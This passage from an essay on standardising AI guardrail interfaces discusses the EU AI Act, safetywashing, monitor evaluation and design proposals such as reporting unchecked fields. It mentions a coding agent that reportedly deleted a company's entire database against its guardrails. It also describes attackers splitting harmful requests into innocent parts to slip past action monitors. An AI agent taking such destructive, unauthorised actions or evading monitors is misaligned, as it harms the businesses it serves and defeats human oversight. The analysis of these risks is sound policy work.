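The EU's AI Act presumes that providers comply if they follow a harmonised standard, which shows how a technical standard can take on the role of a law. Providers may interpret the Act's requirements for themselves, but Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius explain that following a standard is cheaper and less risky. Writing about the 2021 draft, they called standardisation "arguably where the real rule-making in the Draft AI Act will occur". Under that draft, most providers of high-risk systems would also assess their own compliance.

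According to *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a weakness of this approach is that a system counts as compliant if it meets the specification, and the Act doesn't address how the changes made to meet it affect the rest of the system. For instance, a company could pass a test for violent language with a guardrail so strict that it also blocks many harmless messages in dialect.

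Some requirements are also much harder than others to turn into a standard. Toy makers follow separate European standards for trampolines and chemistry sets, whose physical hazards engineers can measure. The AI Act uses the same system to protect fundamental rights, and *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* points out that the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU rules, had never been used for this purpose. Providers of high-risk systems must look for bias in their data, but *Standardised bias?* notes that the Act leaves much of the technical detail to standards bodies. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) warned that precise standards are hard to develop for AI and for nonphysical harms such as discrimination.

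A guardrail standard is hard to agree on partly because it raises moral questions, such as how many harmless messages a company may block to catch one more fraud. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Three pathways for standardisation and ethical disclosure by default*, argue that applying concepts such as fairness inevitably means answering "hard normative questions". European standards bodies typically avoid such questions, according to *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026). A committee that can't agree on an answer may publish only the message format, which is easier to settle.

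The people affected often have little say in the decision. Most experts consulted for the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) said civil society groups face prohibitive barriers, including the time required, the opacity of the process and the dominance of industry. A guardrail vendor can pay an engineer to attend meetings for two years, but a small refugee charity probably can't. The Weizenbaum Institute warns that the EU AI Act's reliance on private governance limits democratic oversight.

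These criticisms concern standards with legal force, which no guardrail interface has yet. Even the AI Act's presumption of compliance can be rebutted. A careful buyer would probably also understand that a message format doesn't guarantee detection. But under the payment-card rules, some businesses relied too heavily on firewalls.

Product descriptions can cause similar confusion. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* reports that PocketOS's founder accused Cursor, the maker of the coding tool, of false safety claims because its documentation mentioned "destructive guardrails". This is one customer's allegation, so the second premise rests mostly on comparisons with other fields. It would be much stronger if a law or a standard contract named a guardrail interface as sufficient protection.

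### What people measure and what they fund

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, showed that a safety measure can reward work on general capabilities. They scored dozens of models on general capability, using tests of knowledge and reasoning, and compared those scores with the models' results on safety benchmarks. The capability scores had a 78.7% correlation with results on MT-Bench, which measures how well answers match human preferences. The capability tests had an average correlation of only 67.5% with one another. A developer could therefore improve this supposed safety result just by training a more capable model. They use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such a gain as progress on safety.

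A guardrail vendor could do something similar by advertising support for more gateways as better protection. But Ren and colleagues studied benchmark results, not budgets, so they showed only that a misleading measure could attract money. François and colleagues come closer to the third premise when they suggest that some developers have an incentive to run simple attack tests. The faults these tests find are easier to fix, but fixing them may not reduce the most important risks. This is the judgement of experienced practitioners, who give no figures to support it.

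Research since 2024 gives some reason for optimism. The monitoring studies by Hossain, Brown, Pramod and their colleagues all examine harm that develops over several steps. The usual measure credits a monitor for a warning at any point, even after the attack is complete. Pramod and colleagues give credit only if the first warning comes between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the attack. The action monitors scored 0.95 on the usual measure when an attacker had split a harmful request into innocent parts, but every monitor did poorly on the new one.

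Existing measures haven't stopped researchers from studying other harms, but vendors have to sell what buyers ask for. If a contract requires only that a product conform to a message format, a vendor gains nothing in the bidding by spending money on detecting harm across sessions.

### How slowly a standard changes

The designers of TLS 1.3 had to make it look like an earlier version to work with older equipment, and a popular guardrail interface could face similar problems. Legal standards can be slow for other reasons. In 2021, the European Commission expected the AI Act's standards to start appearing in 2024 or 2025, according to Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius. In April 2026, *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* reported that work on them was still under way.

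Guardrail interfaces can change much faster while they are new. MCP's next two releases are scheduled about six months apart, and Railway changed its deletion command within days of the PocketOS incident. A gateway company can also update its software without waiting for a standards committee.

Adding a field to an interface is easier than getting tools to fill it in. Suppose an interface gains an optional field called `reversible`, and 10% of tools fill it in during the first year. A guardrail that blocked every call without the field would stop the other 90% of tools from working, so customers would turn that rule off. But if the guardrail accepted those calls, the makers of those tools would have little reason to add the field. The fourth premise is therefore weak when applied to the text of a young standard, but stronger when applied to the many tools that have to supply the information.

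### The case for a minimum

Even a minimal standard could do a lot of good, because many systems have very little protection. TechFeed, summarising InfoQ's *Securing MCP in Production*, reports that the security company Adversa AI scanned more than 500 MCP servers. Adversa found that 38% had no authentication on critical connections, and 43% had flaws that could let an attacker run commands. A guardrail wouldn't fix these faults, and InfoQ argues that a gateway is only one of several necessary layers. But operators who haven't set up authentication are unlikely to have built a custom connection to a guardrail.

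Some harm from lower standards at careful companies could be worth accepting if enough other companies start checking messages. Suppose 1,000 companies each run an assistant that receives 100 harmful messages a day. 600 of the assistants have no guardrail, and 400 have one that misses 5% of harmful messages. A common interface then makes a basic guardrail, which misses 30%, cheap and respectable. Half of the unprotected companies adopt it, but a quarter of the careful ones switch to it to save money.

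| Companies | Number | Missed per day before | Missed per day after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt their first guardrail | 300 | 30,000 | 9,000 |
| Still have none | 300 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Keep the better guardrail | 300 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Switch to the basic one | 100 | 500 | 3,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 62,000 | 43,500 |

The total falls by 30%, even though the 100 companies that switched now miss six times as much as before. The new adopters avoid 21,000 misses and the switchers add 2,500, so total damage would rise only if each added miss did, on average, more than 8.4 times as much damage as each avoided one. That could happen if the switchers were mainly banks and hospitals. The calculation includes only harms that a guardrail can detect, so it leaves out unfair refunds and hidden capabilities.

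A minimum standard doesn't prevent anyone from doing more. A hospital can use a conforming guardrail for ordinary messages and add its own checks for medical advice, and a model developer can test for dangerous capabilities whichever interface its customers use.

A common interface could even make definitions of safety more varied. François and colleagues argue that no model can suit every community and that the people affected by safety tools should help shape them. Their example is Perspective API, Google's service for rating online comments. Early versions rated comments as more toxic if they mentioned words such as "Muslim" or "gay". If an interface let a gateway send a written policy with each request, a gay support group could state that the word "gay" is not a sign of abuse and use the same policy with another vendor.

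Guardrails still make too many mistakes to apply complicated policies reliably. Whoever runs the assistant also sets the policy, so a refugee charity could define safety for its own chatbot, but a job applicant couldn't change the policy of an employer's screening system. Still, for groups that run their own systems, setting the policy is an advantage over using a fixed list of harms chosen by a large vendor.

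A standards body can also give each version an expiry date, so a poor minimum doesn't have to last. On balance, the case for some minimum is strong. The risk of entrenchment is a better reason to design that minimum carefully than to leave every product with its own interface.

### Design choices that would weaken the worry

Graded profiles would let a standard require more from some products without excluding simple ones. One profile could cover single messages, another the history of a session, and a third the effects of tool calls. Many buyers would choose the cheapest, so contracts and regulations should base the required profile on what the assistant can do. A chatbot that gives opening hours might need only the first, while one that can delete data would need all three. Unfair treatment and hidden capabilities would still need separate tests.

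A standard could also make every guardrail state what it didn't check. The monitor built by Hossain and colleagues returns "unknown" when it lacks the evidence to decide, which keeps missing information separate from a clean result. A guardrail's reply could do the same for parts of a check:

```json
{"verdict": "allow",
 "checked": ["message_text"],
 "not_checked": ["earlier_messages", "images", "reversibility"]}
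```

This resembles what Laux and colleagues call "ethical disclosure by default". They want standards to set minimum requirements for testing, documentation and public reporting, so that local people with the legitimacy to make hard moral choices have the information they need. A hospital, for example, might reject a guardrail with a gap that a shoe shop could tolerate.

No guardrail can list every harm it failed to consider. As Pramod and colleagues point out, nobody can know all harmful intentions in advance, so any safety specification is incomplete. A standard should therefore define a short list of inputs and checks, and treat anything a guardrail doesn't report as unchecked.

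People may also stop reading the statements. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse agents' requests. Volunteers who saw only a short description approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Those who also saw the exact action, the user's original instructions and a full log approved 32.5%, and those who saw the same facts with the relevant steps linked together approved 24.2%. The difference between the last two rates could be due to chance. Reviewing the linked version took 33 seconds, compared with 16 for the short description. Half the requests in the study were unsafe, and people who rarely see an unsafe request would probably pay less attention.

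A gateway can avoid this problem by applying the statement automatically. For example, it could refuse any deletion if `not_checked` contains "reversibility", and send the request to a person only in that case.

Extension fields would let vendors try new kinds of information without waiting for the next version of the standard. But without coordination, three vendors might call the same information `origin`, `source` and `lineage`, and customers would need adapters again. The standards body could keep a public register of these fields and add a field to the standard once several unrelated vendors support it.

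Expiry dates work better for conformance marks than for message formats. A product could lose its mark after, say, two years unless it passed the current tests, but gateways could still exchange messages with it. If the old message format stopped working, a small company that had missed an upgrade might lose its guardrail. Laws and contracts also need a rule for what happens if a version expires before its replacement is ready.

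A standards body could ban the word "safe" from its conformance marks with almost no effort, and could enforce the ban through the licence for the mark. The mark could instead read "Message format 1.2, single messages only". The same rule could apply to field names. SafePrompt's `safe: true` might become `listed_attack_found: false`, which is closer to what the check establishes. The ban wouldn't stop vendors from calling their products safe in their advertising.

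Requiring guardrails to report what they did not check would probably help most, because it gives buyers something specific to put in a contract. A bank could require its guardrail to check earlier messages before any transfer, and have the gateway block the transfer if the guardrail reports them as unchecked.
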